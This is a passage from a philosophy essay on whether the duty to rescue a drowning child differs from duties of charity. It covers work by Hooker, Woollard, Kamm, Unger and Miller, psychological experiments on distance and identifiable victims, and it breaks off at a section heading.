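Few people ever give this much, so a limit like Hooker's or Cullity's would rarely excuse anyone from an actual rescue. But the case shows that both theories make the duty to rescue depend on the rescuer's past donations, and most of us don't think it depends on them at all.

Noggle avoids the problem by dropping the limit and treating beneficence as an imperfect duty, a lasting commitment to other people's welfare. In his example, Amy says that restoring her Mustang and touring Europe matter equally to her. She need not spend the same amount on each, but if she spends money on fancy hotels and a rented luxury car for her trip and nothing on the Mustang, we will doubt that she means it. Similarly, someone who makes other people's welfare a central aim must economise on her other aims to leave something for it. Noggle thinks that a moderately affluent person might give something like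 a tithe, a rich person much more, and a desperately poor person little or nothing.

Noggle's argument about the pond uses the example of Edmund, who wants to climb six tall mountains and has climbed three at considerable sacrifice. Edmund sees a billionaire's lost necklace at the bottom of a shallow pond, and the reward would more than pay for another expedition. If he won't wade in, we can hardly believe that he still cares about climbing the mountains, whatever sacrifices he made in the past. For the same reason, he argues, Alice can't ignore the child and still be committed to other people's welfare.

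Hooker complains that imperfect duties leave open how much people must give and can require too little of them. Noggle sees this vagueness as an advantage, since any precise line would let someone finish their duty to help. A more serious problem is that Noggle lets committed people pass up almost any particular chance to help, so he needs to explain why ignoring the child shows a lack of commitment when ignoring a charity's letter does not. He mentions emergencies, unusually good opportunities and being the only person able to help, but without explaining why these matter so much, his theory has the same gap as Hooker's.

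### Bob's Bugatti and Woollard's proposal

Woollard would also give up the single limit on lifetime sacrifice, but she keeps the rest of Hooker's theory. She argues that if what counts as a disaster can vary with the rule someone would have to break, it can also vary with the kind of help someone would have to give. She proposes that what counts as a disaster depends on the sacrifice involved, the relationship between the helper and the potential victim, and how the sacrifice would prevent the harm.

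Her test is a case from Peter Unger. Bob is a successful 70-year-old engineer about to retire. Apart from a $3,000 emergency fund, he has put all his money into a Bugatti, which he cannot insure, and he has parked it near a disused railway siding. A runaway trolley is heading for a small child trapped on the main track. Bob can press a switch to divert the trolley onto the siding, but the trolley will then destroy his car, and he will struggle to make ends meet for the 15 to 20 years he can expect to live.

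Most people think that Bob must press the switch. Far fewer think that a man of his age must give his life savings to famine relief, even though the money would also save at least one child. A theory based only on the size of the sacrifice and the number of lives saved has to treat the two cases alike. Any limit high enough to require Bob to sacrifice his car would also require the donor to give up his savings.

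Woollard explains the difference by how Bob's loss comes about. If his car weren't on the siding, Bob would have no reason not to divert the trolley, so his property is part of what stands between the child and safety, while the donor's savings don't stand between anyone and safety. If Bob's car were instead safe in a garage and he could sell it to pay for a sick child's operation, he would lose just as much, but this explanation wouldn't apply.

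The case can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who agrees with Unger that rescues do not differ in kind from other ways of helping could argue that Bob's duty shows how much we all owe. To resist this, Woollard needs an explanation that does more than describe the verdicts she wants to keep.

Woollard's proposal makes "disaster" a technical term, so the same event can be a disaster for one purpose and not for another. Suppose John can spare one Londoner a year of torture only by lying to Harriet and undergoing three months of torture himself. In Woollard's view, the Londoner's suffering is bad enough to justify the lie, but it may not be bad enough to require John to be tortured. It would be permissible and reasonable for him to make the sacrifice, but he does not have to.

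This gives Woollard an answer to Hooker's claim that any limit implies a point at which people may refuse further sacrifices. She can agree that there is such a point for charity without accepting that someone who has reached it may refuse every other kind of sacrifice. Alice may have given Oxfam all that she is required to give and still have to wade into the pond. The duty to rescue has a limit too, because Woollard allows people who face one unusual emergency after another to say eventually that they have sacrificed enough, but Alice's donations don't count towards that limit.

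Hooker's method seems to favour the change. A rule requiring people to pull a drowning child out of shallow water, however much they have already given, would save lives and be easy to teach, because hardly anyone wants to walk past. He has come close to accepting this. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in January 2023, he credits Woollard with explaining how the disaster rule can avoid both excessive demands and a counterintuitive limit on helping. He raises no objection there, but he does not withdraw his earlier claim that people may at some point refuse to do more.

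The proposal works only if ponds differ from charities in a way the best code could recognise. The code can't just state that drowning nearby counts and dying of malaria abroad doesn't, because a child learning it would ask why, just as she would about pain on Tuesdays. Woollard answers that some cases involve the helper personally, for example because she is close by or is the only one who can help, and that people naturally find the victim's need more pressing in such cases. That would make the rule easier to teach, but it is less clear that it gives the child with malaria a good reason why her life should have a weaker claim on Alice.

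## Whether distance and salience matter to the duty to rescue

The child in Alice's pond differs from a child with malaria abroad in two obvious ways, proximity and salience. Proximity is how physically close the helper, or her means of helping, is to the person in danger, and the child in the pond is a few steps from Alice. Salience is how strongly a person's need holds the helper's attention, and it is hard for Alice to think about anything else while the child is splashing in front of her. If either difference matters morally, it might give the rescue exception the boundary it needs.

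Proximity and salience usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a toddler slips silently into a garden pond while a neighbour reads on the other side of the hedge, two metres away. The toddler is near, but his need isn't salient to her. Later she is on a video call with a stranger 5,000 miles away when he clutches his chest and falls off his chair. His need is highly salient to her despite the distance.

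Salience also differs from knowledge. The neighbour has an excuse for not saving the toddler, because she didn't know he was there. Someone who has just read a charity's letter lacks that excuse because she knows that children are dying, though she may have forgotten it by the time she has opened the rest of her post.

### Two ponds and a machine

Comparing Singer's pond with a famine can't show whether distance matters, because the two differ in many other ways. The philosopher Frances Kamm therefore builds pairs of cases that differ only in distance. In her Near Alone case, a visitor to a foreign country walks past a pond where many children are drowning. The visitor alone sees them and can save only one, by putting the $500 in her pocket into a machine that triggers rescue equipment. The equipment is certain to scoop the child out. In Far Alone, the pond is in a distant part of the country.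 The visitor alone knows about the children, and the same $500 will trigger the same equipment.

The odd details rule out other explanations. The visitor is a foreigner in both cases, so she has no special tie to either group of children. She pays the same amount, is equally sure that it will work, and is the only person who can help. In both cases, children will still be drowning after she has done what she can, just as people will still be starving after someone gives to famine relief.

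Kamm's intuition is that the visitor has a stronger duty to spend the $500 in Near Alone. She concludes only that nearness can make a duty stronger, not that the distant child has no claim.

She also points out that the two sides of the debate have different burdens of proof. One properly matched pair of cases in which distance makes a difference is enough to show that it sometimes matters, but a pair in which it makes no difference doesn't show that it never matters, because another feature of that pair may cancel or hide its effect. This is a fair point about method, but it relies heavily on readers' reactions to a few strange cases, and a reader who doesn't react more strongly to Near Alone has so far been given no other reason to agree with her.

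### Near to what?

In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2012) describes a "Standard View" on which the question is whether we have a stronger duty to aid strangers just because they are physically near us. She thinks this view leaves out several distances that could matter.

In one of Kamm's examples, a person standing at one end of India has arms so long that she can reach a child drowning at the other end. Kamm treats this as a case of nearness, so distance is measured from the part of the helper that can reach the child, not from the rest of her body. Kamm also considers helpers who are far away but whose means of helping are close to the victim, as when someone in London owns a boat moored beside a man drowning in Lagos. A helper can also be near the threat but far from its victims. For example, a hiker who finds a dam starting to crack may have a strong duty to the people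 living fifty miles downstream.

On Kamm's view, the relevant distance is from the agent or her means to the victim or the threat. This is more plausible than measuring from one body to another, but it also counts more people as near. Anyone with means of helping in many places is near many people, and it is unclear how far an AI system is from someone typing to it on a phone.

A teaching page from the University of Southampton summarises Kamm's argument for why these distances should affect what we owe. Close things seem more important than distant ones from a person's own perspective, and morality allows people to act from this "agent-centred" perspective. If they do, they acquire strong duties to those near them. Someone who spends her money on her own projects when it would do more good elsewhere is relying on the special importance of her own place in the world, so she can't treat a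 child drowning near her as just one more of the world's needy children.

This idea is attractive because it ties the duty to rescue to the freedom that limits like Murphy's and Hooker's protect, but it makes the duty conditional on using that freedom. Someone who never favours herself and spends every hour where it will do the most good seems not to have acquired the special duty, so she could pass a child drowning in a pond on her way to save more people elsewhere. Miller's *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* describes a similar case, in which a man is hurrying to catch the weekly plane to a famine relief operation that will stall unless he is there to direct it. Miller believes the man must still stop for a drowning child. If Miller is right, the duty can't depend on the man's having favoured himself.

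In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality," Singer denies that distance matters in itself. He grants that we are more likely to help a person who is physically near, but says this doesn't show that we *ought* to help that person ahead of someone farther away. If we accept a principle of impartiality or equality, he argues, we can't discriminate against people merely because they are far from us. He allows that distance can matter indirectly, because we may be better placed to judge what a nearby person needs and to provide it. That would be a reason to help people nearby first, but only when we couldn't help someone far away just as well.

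Kamm can reply that treating people as equals doesn't require treating every relation to them as irrelevant. A parent who feeds her own daughter first doesn't think that other people's daughters are worth less. But while we can say a good deal about why being someone's parent matters, it is much harder to say why being 200 metres from them does, once we set aside everything that usually comes with being nearby.

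Even if Kamm is right that nearness matters, nearness alone would be a poor test of what counts as a rescue. A radio operator who hears a distress call from a ship 200 miles away is dealing with an emergency, and nobody would think the distance weakens the sailors' claim to help. A well-off family in Mumbai may live a short walk from thousands of people in ongoing need. If nearness alone turned need into a rescue, the exception would cover all of those people, leaving the family with no effective limit on what it owes, but would not cover the sailors. Kamm can reject this result because she argues only that nearness is one factor among others, but a defender of the exception who relies on her argument still needs those other factors.

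### The Vintage Sedan and the Envelope

Peter Unger thinks salience rather than distance explains why people judge the pond and the famine so differently. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), he starts with a pair of cases in which nearly every consideration favours helping the distant victims.

In the Vintage Sedan case, you have put a lot of time and money into restoring an old Mercedes, your one luxury. At a quiet country crossroads you find a man who badly cut his leg on rusty barbed wire while trespassing to watch birds. He won't die, but he will lose the leg unless you drive him to a hospital fifty miles away. His blood would soak the leather seats, and restoring them would cost more than $5,000. You drive off, and he loses the leg.

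In the Envelope case, UNICEF writes to ask you for $100. You correctly believe that more than thirty additional children will soon die if you don't send it. You throw the letter away, and the children die.

Most people condemn the driver severely and think the person who ignored the letter did nothing very wrong. Yet the driver was protecting over fifty times as much money. He let one man lose a leg, while the other person let thirty children die, and the injured man was partly to blame for his own injury. Unger asks what could make the driver's conduct worse, and tests possible answers by changing one or two details at a time.

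He tests whether distance matters by changing how far away the victims are. In the Bungalow Compound, you are staying at a poor tropical resort when an appeal arrives on behalf of children dying nearby. If you ignore it, most people judge you about as leniently as they did in the Envelope. In CB Radios, the injured trespasser calls you over a two-way radio from miles away. If you refuse to fetch him, most people judge you about as harshly as they did in the Vintage Sedan.

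| Unger's case | Where the victims are | Is their need conspicuous? | Usual judgement of not helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vintage Sedan | Nearby | Yes | Harsh |
| CB Radios | Miles away | Yes | Harsh |
| Bungalow Compound | Nearby | No | Lenient |
| Envelope | Abroad | No | Lenient |

Judgements about whether someone must help depend on how conspicuous the need is, not on how far away it is. Unger attributes this to what he calls futility thinking. When we think about distant poverty, we think of so much suffering that our help would barely reduce it, so helping seems pointless. When we see a man bleeding at a crossroads, we forget the wider suffering and see one person whose problem we can solve.

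But Unger doesn't think a conspicuous need gives anyone a stronger claim. The children in the Envelope would gain as much from being saved if their photographs were less striking, and the person reading the letter still knows about them after she stops thinking about them. He calls his position Liberationism because it aims to free our basic values from reactions that distort them. His opponents, the Preservationists, think our reactions to particular cases generally reflect those values. A Liberationist thinks our harsh judgement of the driver is correct and our lenient judgement in the Envelope is mistaken.

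A rescue exception based on salience would be strange. Someone could avoid a duty by crossing the road before she saw the pond clearly, and a charity could give its readers new duties by printing more vivid photographs. Salience may still affect how we judge a person's character. Murphy's remarks about callousness fit here, since it is more callous to leave someone who is screaming for help than to throw away a charity's leaflet. But this difference in character doesn't show that the duty to save the drowning child is different from the duty to give to the charity, which is what a rescue exception requires.

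### Kamm's reply to Unger

Kamm replies in *Intricate Ethics* (2007) by applying her method to salience as well. She supposes that the visitor in Far Alone can see the distant pond as clearly as the visitor in Near Alone sees hers, so both needs are salient. She still finds a stronger duty in the near case, and concludes that nearness, not salience, produces the intuition that the near visitor has a strong obligation.

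Her point about the burden of proof counts against Unger too. The Bungalow Compound shows at most that nearness makes no difference to that one appeal, where the need is widespread and continuing and plenty of other people could send money. In CB Radios, by contrast, the trespasser has asked one particular driver for help, and that driver may be the only person listening. Either feature could produce a strict judgement even if salience made no difference, so the cases in the table aren't directly comparable.

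Unger could answer that Kamm hasn't made salience equal. Readers who imagine standing beside a pond also imagine the noise, the cold water and the other children's faces, and they probably can't imagine a distant pond in the same way just because they are instructed to. If they can't, the near case may still be more gripping, and salience may be causing the intuition that Kamm uses to rule out salience.

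Kamm and Unger disagree partly about whether people can reliably tell which detail of a story they are reacting to. This is a psychological question, and experimenters can study it by giving many people different versions of a story and comparing their answers.

### Experiments on distance

Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann published five experiments on this question in their 2013 paper *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation*. They suspected that physical nearness affects people's judgements only through factors that usually accompany it. A nearby helper tends to learn about the victim more directly, is more likely to belong to the victim's group, and is usually better able to help.

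One experiment separated distance from effectiveness by asking participants to judge two people who could help a victim, one near and one far. In one version, the helpers had to travel to the victim, so the nearer one could do more good. In the other, each could warn the victim by text message, which works equally well from anywhere. Participants thought the nearer person had a stronger obligation only in the first version.

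Across the five experiments, distance itself did not affect judgements of obligation once Nagel and Waldmann controlled for the factors that usually accompany it. They supported this with conventional tests, which can only fail to find an effect, and with Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data favour there being none.

Joshua Greene reports a different result in *Moral Tribes* (2013), from an experiment by his student Jay Musen. Some participants imagined they were on holiday in a poor country when a typhoon struck, and could help by giving to a relief effort. 68% of them said they had an obligation to help. Others imagined sitting at home while a friend on the same holiday showed them the devastation live on a smartphone. They had much the same information and could give in the same way, but only 34% said they had an obligation.

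This is very close to the case of someone far away but vivid on a screen, and the difference is large, but distance may not be the cause. The tourist is a guest in the stricken country, has perhaps been enjoying its beaches, and is living through the same disaster as the victims. The person at home only has a friend who is living through it. Nagel and Waldmann's results suggest that connections like these explain the difference, rather than distance itself.

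The findings challenge Kamm's view but don't refute it. She relies on readers' intuitions about cases that differ only in distance, and when experimenters equalise the other factors, most people don't seem to share hers. However, in the text-message case, the helper is far from the victim but has a means of helping that reaches him instantly. On Kamm's wider definition of nearness, both helpers might count as near, and she would then expect people to judge them alike. To test her view properly, experimenters would have to vary the location of the means as well as the helper's location.

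### One named child

Psychologists have studied salience mostly through the identifiable-victim effect, the supposed tendency to give more to an identified person than to anonymous or statistical victims. In the best-known demonstration, *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid participants $5 to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her picture gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of people short of food gave $1.17.

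Small and colleagues also tested whether people could learn to value lives consistently. They told some participants about the effect before asking them to give. This made donations more consistent, but only by reducing gifts to Rokia to $1.36. Gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26.

A meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only r = 0.05 between whether the victim was identified and how people responded. Identification therefore accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in responses (r² = 0.0025). Psychologists and fundraisers had for years treated this "identifiable victim effect" as well established.

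Even that may be too high. Feldman, a psychologist who worked with Maximilian Maier and others on a reanalysis of the same data, summarised the results in a signed peer review. The three studies with the greatest statistical power had found almost no effect. One of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. After correcting for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish positive results and leave out null ones, the team estimated the correlation at 0.002, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.004. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

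Maier and colleagues then repeated two of the 2007 studies with about 1,000 online participants. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as a failure. To three decimal places, identifying the victim explained none of the variation in donations, and the upper end of the interval was only 0.3%. However, these participants said what they *would* give, whereas those in 2007 gave away real money. Maier and colleagues suggest that people are actually insensitive to numbers and give about the same to help one victim as to help a great many, which can look like a preference for the one.

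Other recent work mostly agrees. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported in 2005 that the effect was limited to single victims and driven by empathy. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, participants were no more willing to contribute to one identified victim than to one unidentified victim. An earlier paper, *The elusive power of the individual victim*, also found no advantage for appeals about one victim over appeals about many. Meier, in *Compassion for all*, studied real donations on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe and found that projects raised more when the group of victims seemed larger. This was not an experiment, so the projects may have differed in ways the analysis missed, but the finding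 is some evidence against the idea that people are especially moved to help a single victim.

In July 2026, René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam published a working paper that checks which findings about charitable giving hold up when other researchers test them. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that the identifiable-victim effect didn't hold up in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. The effect of asking people directly to give did hold up.

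*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* may offer the most useful result for Unger's argument. Across its five experiments, identifying a victim reliably made participants feel more, but it didn't reliably make them give more. In four of the studies, people donated more when they were asked how much they would give to help one child before being asked how much they would give to help the whole group.

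These experiments don't refute Unger, because they measure donations and his claim was about how harshly we judge people who don't help. All the participants were also reading an appeal, much like the person with the Envelope. A name and a photograph make an appeal a little more vivid, but far less vivid than a man bleeding beside the car. Still, some of his readers might cite the identifiable-victim effect as proof that conspicuousness distorts our response to need, and the findings undermine that argument.

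### From reactions to duties

Even if psychologists established exactly why people judge the driver in the Vintage Sedan harshly and the reader of the letter in the Envelope leniently, that would not settle what either of them owed. An argument for dismissing a moral judgement on psychological grounds needs two premises, that a certain feature causes the judgement and that the feature is morally irrelevant. Experiments can support the first, but the second is a moral claim and has to rest on Singer's appeal to impartiality or Unger's remarks about dull photographs.

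The findings are still relevant when someone defends a moral distinction by saying that nearly everyone draws it, because Nagel and Waldmann give us reason to doubt that nearly everyone does so for distance. It also matters if people attend to nearness because nearby helpers are usually more effective, as Singer allows they are. That habit would be sensible in most cases but misleading in the rest, such as when a text message would be enough.

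Miller objects to explaining the duty of rescue away like this. He finds it unsatisfying to treat conspicuousness as psychologically powerful but morally irrelevant, as Unger does, because we still believe we must save the person in front of us even when we are certain that we could prevent more deaths by moving on. He thinks a good account of this belief must explain its source without undermining it. In his own account, nearness matters because it normally makes a direct encounter possible. But a belief can survive reflection and still be false, just as the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after we have measured them and know they are equal.

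If conspicuousness is irrelevant, as Unger argues, we should judge the driver and the reader of the letter by the same standard. The harder problem for him is showing which standard to use. We could become stricter about the Envelope or more lenient about the Vintage Sedan. The people who learned about the identifiable-victim effect in 2007 moved in the lenient direction and gave Rokia less. Unger thinks that conspicuous need corrects our thinking by interrupting a false sense of futility, so we see most clearly at the crossroads. That is plausible, since helping one person is not pointless just because others still need help. But someone worried about Singer's demands could say that conspicuous need distorts our thinking by making us forget everyone else who needs us and everything we have already given.

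Either way, Alice's case becomes harder for a defender of limits. Under the rescue exception, her past donations excuse her from paying for another malaria treatment but not from wading into the pond. That is justified only if the two children differ in a way that affects what she owes them. If nearness and salience only explain why the drowning child affects us more, they can't justify a rescue exception for a woman beside a pond or for an AI system reading a message.

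## Personal encounter, sole ability to help, urgency and rarity

Someone standing beside a pond where a child is drowning usually differs from distant strangers in more than distance. She may be the only person who can reach the child in time, and the child may be looking straight at her. She has a few minutes to act, and she will probably never be in this position again. If one of these features matters morally, nearness could be a rough sign of it, and the rescue exception could have a boundary after all.

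In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, the political theorist David Miller looks for such a feature. He agrees with Singer that physical distance does not matter morally in itself, but he thinks being close to someone in danger normally creates a relationship that does.

### What Miller wants to explain

Miller thinks the duty to rescue is a duty of justice, which means that the victim has a right to be rescued and other people may enforce the duty. Suppose a man who can't swim shares a beach with a strong swimmer who is calmly watching a bather drown. Miller thinks the non-swimmer may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea, and if that doesn't work, he may throw in the lens to show that he means it. Few people would allow anyone to threaten or destroy the property of someone who read a charity's letter and didn't donate.

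The bather's need gives everyone who could help a reason to do so. It is harder to explain why one person has an enforceable duty just because she was passing, which the British judge Lord Reid called "mere accidental propinquity". Some philosophers answer that citizens have implicitly agreed to protect each other. Miller replies that a tourist has just as strong a duty to rescue a stranger abroad. He also rejects T. M. Scanlon's principle that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad at a slight or even moderate sacrifice, because it doesn't distinguish rescues from other chances to relieve hardship.

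Miller offers three explanations of his own: the victim depends on this rescuer alone, the two meet face to face, and the victim is within the rescuer's personal space.

### The only person who can help

To save someone from drowning, a rescuer has to notice the danger and act quickly, and usually only a person nearby can do both. The victim's life then depends on what that one person decides. Her sole ability to help would explain why the duty falls on her in particular, and why the duty to relieve poverty, which many people could help with, doesn't fall on any one person in the same way.

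The dissertation *Reason for Rescue* gives two arguments for why this relation, which it calls unique dependence, matters. One is that the rescuer controls the victim's situation. If she lets the victim die to reduce suffering elsewhere, she treats one person's value as interchangeable with other people's. The other is that a particular person can say she would almost certainly have lived if the rescuer had tried. No particular person can say this when someone doesn't give to famine relief.

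Bauhn (2011), in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*, tests a similar idea with an imagined case. You are hurrying to post money that will save ten people from starvation, but only if you post it today. On the way you pass a drowning child, and if you stop, the post office will close before you get there. Bauhn thinks you must stop, because only you can save the child, whereas someone else could still send money to the ten. If nobody else could help the ten either, he thinks you should save them instead, because the numbers count only when the child and the ten depend on you equally.

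"Only you can help" may mean that nobody else is able to, or that nobody else is going to. Pummer and Crisp (2020), in *Rescue and personal involvement*, separate the two. A child is drowning ten miles away, and $500 will pay for his rescue. In one version, you are the only person who can pay. In the other, several people could pay, but you are certain they won't. Pummer and Crisp don't find a stricter duty in the first version. The child will die without your $500 in both, so it is hard to see why his claim should be weaker when other people could have saved him but won't.

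Bauhn avoids this problem by counting your help as necessary whenever nobody else will help. Parents, a lifeguard or the person who pushed the child into the water would have a prior duty to act. If they refuse, you have what he calls a duty of necessity, and they are to blame both for failing the child and for leaving the rescue to you.

This looser test may cover charity too, since Singer's argument for giving a sixth pound also relied on other people not giving. Bauhn replies that we can rarely trace a death abroad to one missing donation, so nothing shows why the duty should fall on you rather than your neighbour. But he accepts that if people would die without your money, you would have to send it, unless that took away part of your own basic well-being (your life and the abilities you need to act at all). The boundary then depends on how well we can trace the effects of a donation,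 and a charity could move it by keeping better records.

Sole ability to help seems to have some moral weight even without the other features. Suppose a hospital abroad tells a man with an extremely rare blood type that he is the only known donor for a patient who will need a transfusion some time this year. He has never met her and has months to respond, but giving blood is easy, and it seems clearly wrong for him to refuse. The case also suggests that a duty of this kind doesn't need an emergency.

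### Meeting face to face

Miller's next explanation appeals to personal encounter, which occurs when the rescuer recognises that the victim needs help and the victim recognises that the rescuer can give it. They may exchange words or only a look. Miller thinks this creates a temporary relationship, and that it would be appalling to walk away at that point because helping was inconvenient. The explanation has some force, because someone who walks away is refusing another person and not merely passing up an opportunity to do good.

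The clearest counterexample is an unconscious victim. A child floating face down can't look at anyone or ask for help, yet nobody thinks this weakens the duty to pull her out. Miller accepts that people can be close without an encounter, and that an encounter can happen at a distance, for instance over the Internet, though he questions whether a distant encounter matters in the same way as meeting face to face.

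Woollard is more willing to count remote contact. In her Wealthy Drivers case, adapted from one of Unger's, a man with a badly wounded leg appeals to you over a two-way radio. Helping him will do $5,000 worth of damage to your car. Three other drivers, all closer and far richer than you, can also hear him but don't want to get involved. Woollard thinks you must help. Since you are neither nearby nor the only person who could help, she attributes the duty to the conversation.

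Pummer and Crisp suspect that this reaction has other explanations, since you surely owe the man an answer, and once you answer you will probably tell him that you are on your way, which is a promise. In their version, a child pleads over the radio from ten miles away, and you can pay $500 to save him only if you switch the radio off immediately, though many other people could also pay. They don't find a stricter duty here than if you had heard about the child on the news. Woollard could reply that a call you have to cut off before answering is hardly a conversation, so their case removes part of what it was meant to test.

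An ordinary wrong number may be a better test. Suppose a caller who has misdialled mentions that she won't be able to afford the medicine she needs next year. The man who answered has now talked with her, and may well feel moved to help. But it is hard to believe that her mistake gives him a strict duty to pay for her medicine when he had no such duty to the thousands of people in her position who never called him.

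### Personal space

People claim some authority over the area around their bodies. They arrange their belongings in it and object when a stranger stands too close. Miller suggests that this authority brings responsibility. We shouldn't leave hazards where someone might innocently walk into them, and by extension we should deal with serious harm that threatens other people within that area. If this argument worked, it would make nearness both necessary and sufficient for a duty to rescue.

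But personal space usually extends only a few paces, and Miller thinks a lone bystander may have to save a swimmer a hundred yards away. He answers that the space can change size. A woman who is being stalked can demand that the stalker leave the whole area in which she can see him, even if he never comes close. An emergency might expand personal space in a similar way.

This answer is circular, because we can measure the stretched space only by asking how far the duty to rescue extends, which is what the space was supposed to explain. The stalked woman's complaint also may not be about an area, since she would object just as much to someone who watched her through a telescope from a mile away.

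Miller has a better answer to the worry that people could escape the duty by walking away. He says that once nearness creates the duty, it lasts until the rescuer carries it out or the situation changes, for instance because a more competent rescuer arrives. But nobody has a duty to go where rescues are likely. A person who stays away from beaches so that they won't have to rescue anyone is "something of a moral louse" but hasn't wronged anyone who drowns there.

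Being physically close to someone adds little to your duty to help them unless their need is urgent. Suppose a passenger on a long flight sees from a letter that the man asleep beside her has a disease that will kill him in several years unless someone pays for treatment. He is well inside her personal space, but that doesn't seem to make her owe him the money.

Miller is willing to combine the personal space argument with sole ability and personal encounter rather than rely on it alone, because in standard cases nearness brings all three. Nearness would then be enough for a duty to rescue when the victim is in immediate danger and the rescue requires little sacrifice, but it might not be necessary. A distant person could also have the duty in exceptional cases, such as when a drone operator spots someone in danger through a remote camera.

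### When several people could help

Once a second capable person arrives, neither is the only one who can help. Miller thinks the duty then belongs to the group, whose members must find a fair way to divide the work. They might draw straws, or divide it without speaking, as when two people each take an oar and a third pushes the boat out. Justice then requires each person to do their part. But if the others send one man into the water because they dislike people of his type, justice doesn't require him to go.

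Miller also denies that when one person refuses to do their share, it passes to someone else. He compares this to two men who borrow a woman's car and accidentally damage it. If one won't pay his half of the repair bill, the other doesn't owe her the whole amount. So if five people are drowning and four of the five bystanders turn away, the fifth has a duty of justice to save one person.

After that, Miller thinks she has a very strong reason to save the others, and often a humanitarian duty if the sacrifice isn't excessive. She would be at fault for leaving, but this duty is generally unenforceable, and the people she left could not say she had wronged them. Similarly, if a lifeguard insists on finishing his beer and sandwich first, a sunbather who swims out in his place is acting on a humanitarian duty and can demand compensation from him afterwards.

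This gives a better result for Jane and John than Murphy's theory. Murphy says Jane does nothing wrong by leaving the second child, whereas Miller can say she fails in a duty. But it is unclear whether a lifetime limit on beneficence would cover humanitarian duties. If it did, Alice, who has already reached her limit, would have to save a drowning child if she were alone, but could walk past the same child if four idle strangers stood on the bank.

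Miller argues that bystanders make a difference to what Alice owes because they are refusing to help, not unable to. Principles of justice, he says, set out what people should do on the assumption that others will follow them too. That is a good reason to blame the four strangers, but it is less clear why the child should lose a right against Alice because they refuse. Bauhn holds that only the sacrifice involved limits what a rescuer must do, not the fairness of her share. His view fits the rescue exception more easily, because the child's claim on Alice stays the same however many people are on the bank.

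### Woollard's two duties

Miller starts from what happens between two people, while Woollard starts from the need for a boundary. In her book *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), she argues that people have a duty to contribute regularly to ongoing need and a separate duty to make substantial sacrifices when they are personally involved in a crisis. A person can be involved by being near the victim, being the only one who can help, or having a personal encounter with the victim. Any one of these is normally enough. A substantial sacrifice might mean paying $500 up front, or even losing a body part or long-term financial security as a side effect of helping.

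Woollard divides the duties this way because two considerations conflict. People in danger need help, which sometimes requires a large sacrifice from the helper. But the helper's body and resources must also be mostly hers to use, or her body wouldn't really belong to her. If every stranger in need could require a large sacrifice, she would control very little. Morality must therefore require large sacrifices in some cases, but only a limited set. Woollard chooses features such as closeness and contact because they make the victim's need especially prominent to the helper, and she doesn't claim that they matter in their own right.

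Pummer and Crisp test nearness the same way they tested the other two features. You are hiking in a foreign country when you hear on the radio that a child is drowning ten metres away, on the other side of a very tall brick wall. You can't reach him, but $500 will activate a machine that scoops him out, and many other people could pay. They don't think your duty is stricter than it would be if he were ten miles away. In a second case, one child is behind the wall, five others are ten miles away, and you can save either the one or the five for $500. They think you should save the five. On Woollard's account, if nearness makes you personally involved with the one child, you would not be permitted to save the five, though Pummer and Crisp note that she briefly expresses doubts about this later in her book.

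These cases are good evidence against the claim that each feature is enough by itself. They don't show that the features don't matter in combination, as at an ordinary pond, where all of them are present. Pummer and Crisp also say they address only Woollard's arguments from intuitions about cases. Her argument that morality needs a limited set of cases doesn't require nearness to matter in every case that isolates it, because rules that people can live by often use features that are only roughly right.

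That argument has weaknesses too, because many features could pick out a small set of cases. A rule requiring large sacrifices only for strangers who share your birthday would protect people's bodies and resources just as well. Woollard can reject this rule because sharing a birthday doesn't make anyone's need salient, but then the argument depends largely on salience, which Unger gave good reasons to distrust.

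### A definite act for a definite person

In *Distance, Determinacy and the Duty to Aid*, a reply to Kamm, Igneski (2001) proposes that determinacy, rather than distance, matters to the duty to aid. A situation is morally determinate when it connects a particular rescuer with a particular victim and requires a definite act now. At the pond, Alice must pull out this child, whereas someone who wants to help the world's poor has to decide whom to help, how and when.

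Igneski's dissertation, *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), explains why rescue is a perfect duty and helping the needy an imperfect one. A helper finishes the duty to rescue by doing the required act. The duty to help the needy requires her to adopt their welfare as an end, and although she can do her share, she never finishes it. Igneski claims that the two duties require different things, not that one is always stronger.

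This is an attractive explanation of why people have a choice about giving to charity but not about rescuing someone from a pond. It also suggests a reply to Kamm's Near Alone and Far Alone cases. The act is equally definite in each, so if determinacy is what counts, the duty to help at the distant pond should be just as strict as the duty at the near one.

The duty to rescue doesn't require a definite victim, though. If two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, she may choose which to save, but she may not leave both to drown. Kamm's visitor is in the same position, since many children are in the pond and she can save only one.

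A fundraiser could also make almost any need determinate. Suppose a hospital writes to tell you that a boy named Daniel will lose his place for heart surgery unless you send $250 by Friday, and that it has asked nobody else. The letter specifies the person, the act and the deadline. If determinacy is enough, you have a strict duty to pay. If the hospital sends you a similar letter every week, you face the thousand requests again, and each payment fulfills only one of your duties.

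Schroeder argues that theories that treat aid as a duty to adopt an end or a maxim have the same gap as Noggle's. They don't explain why the commitment always requires a rescue but only sometimes a donation. Igneski appeals to determinacy to explain the difference, but the letter about Daniel shows that determinacy doesn't always separate rescue from charity where most people would.

### How bad and how soon

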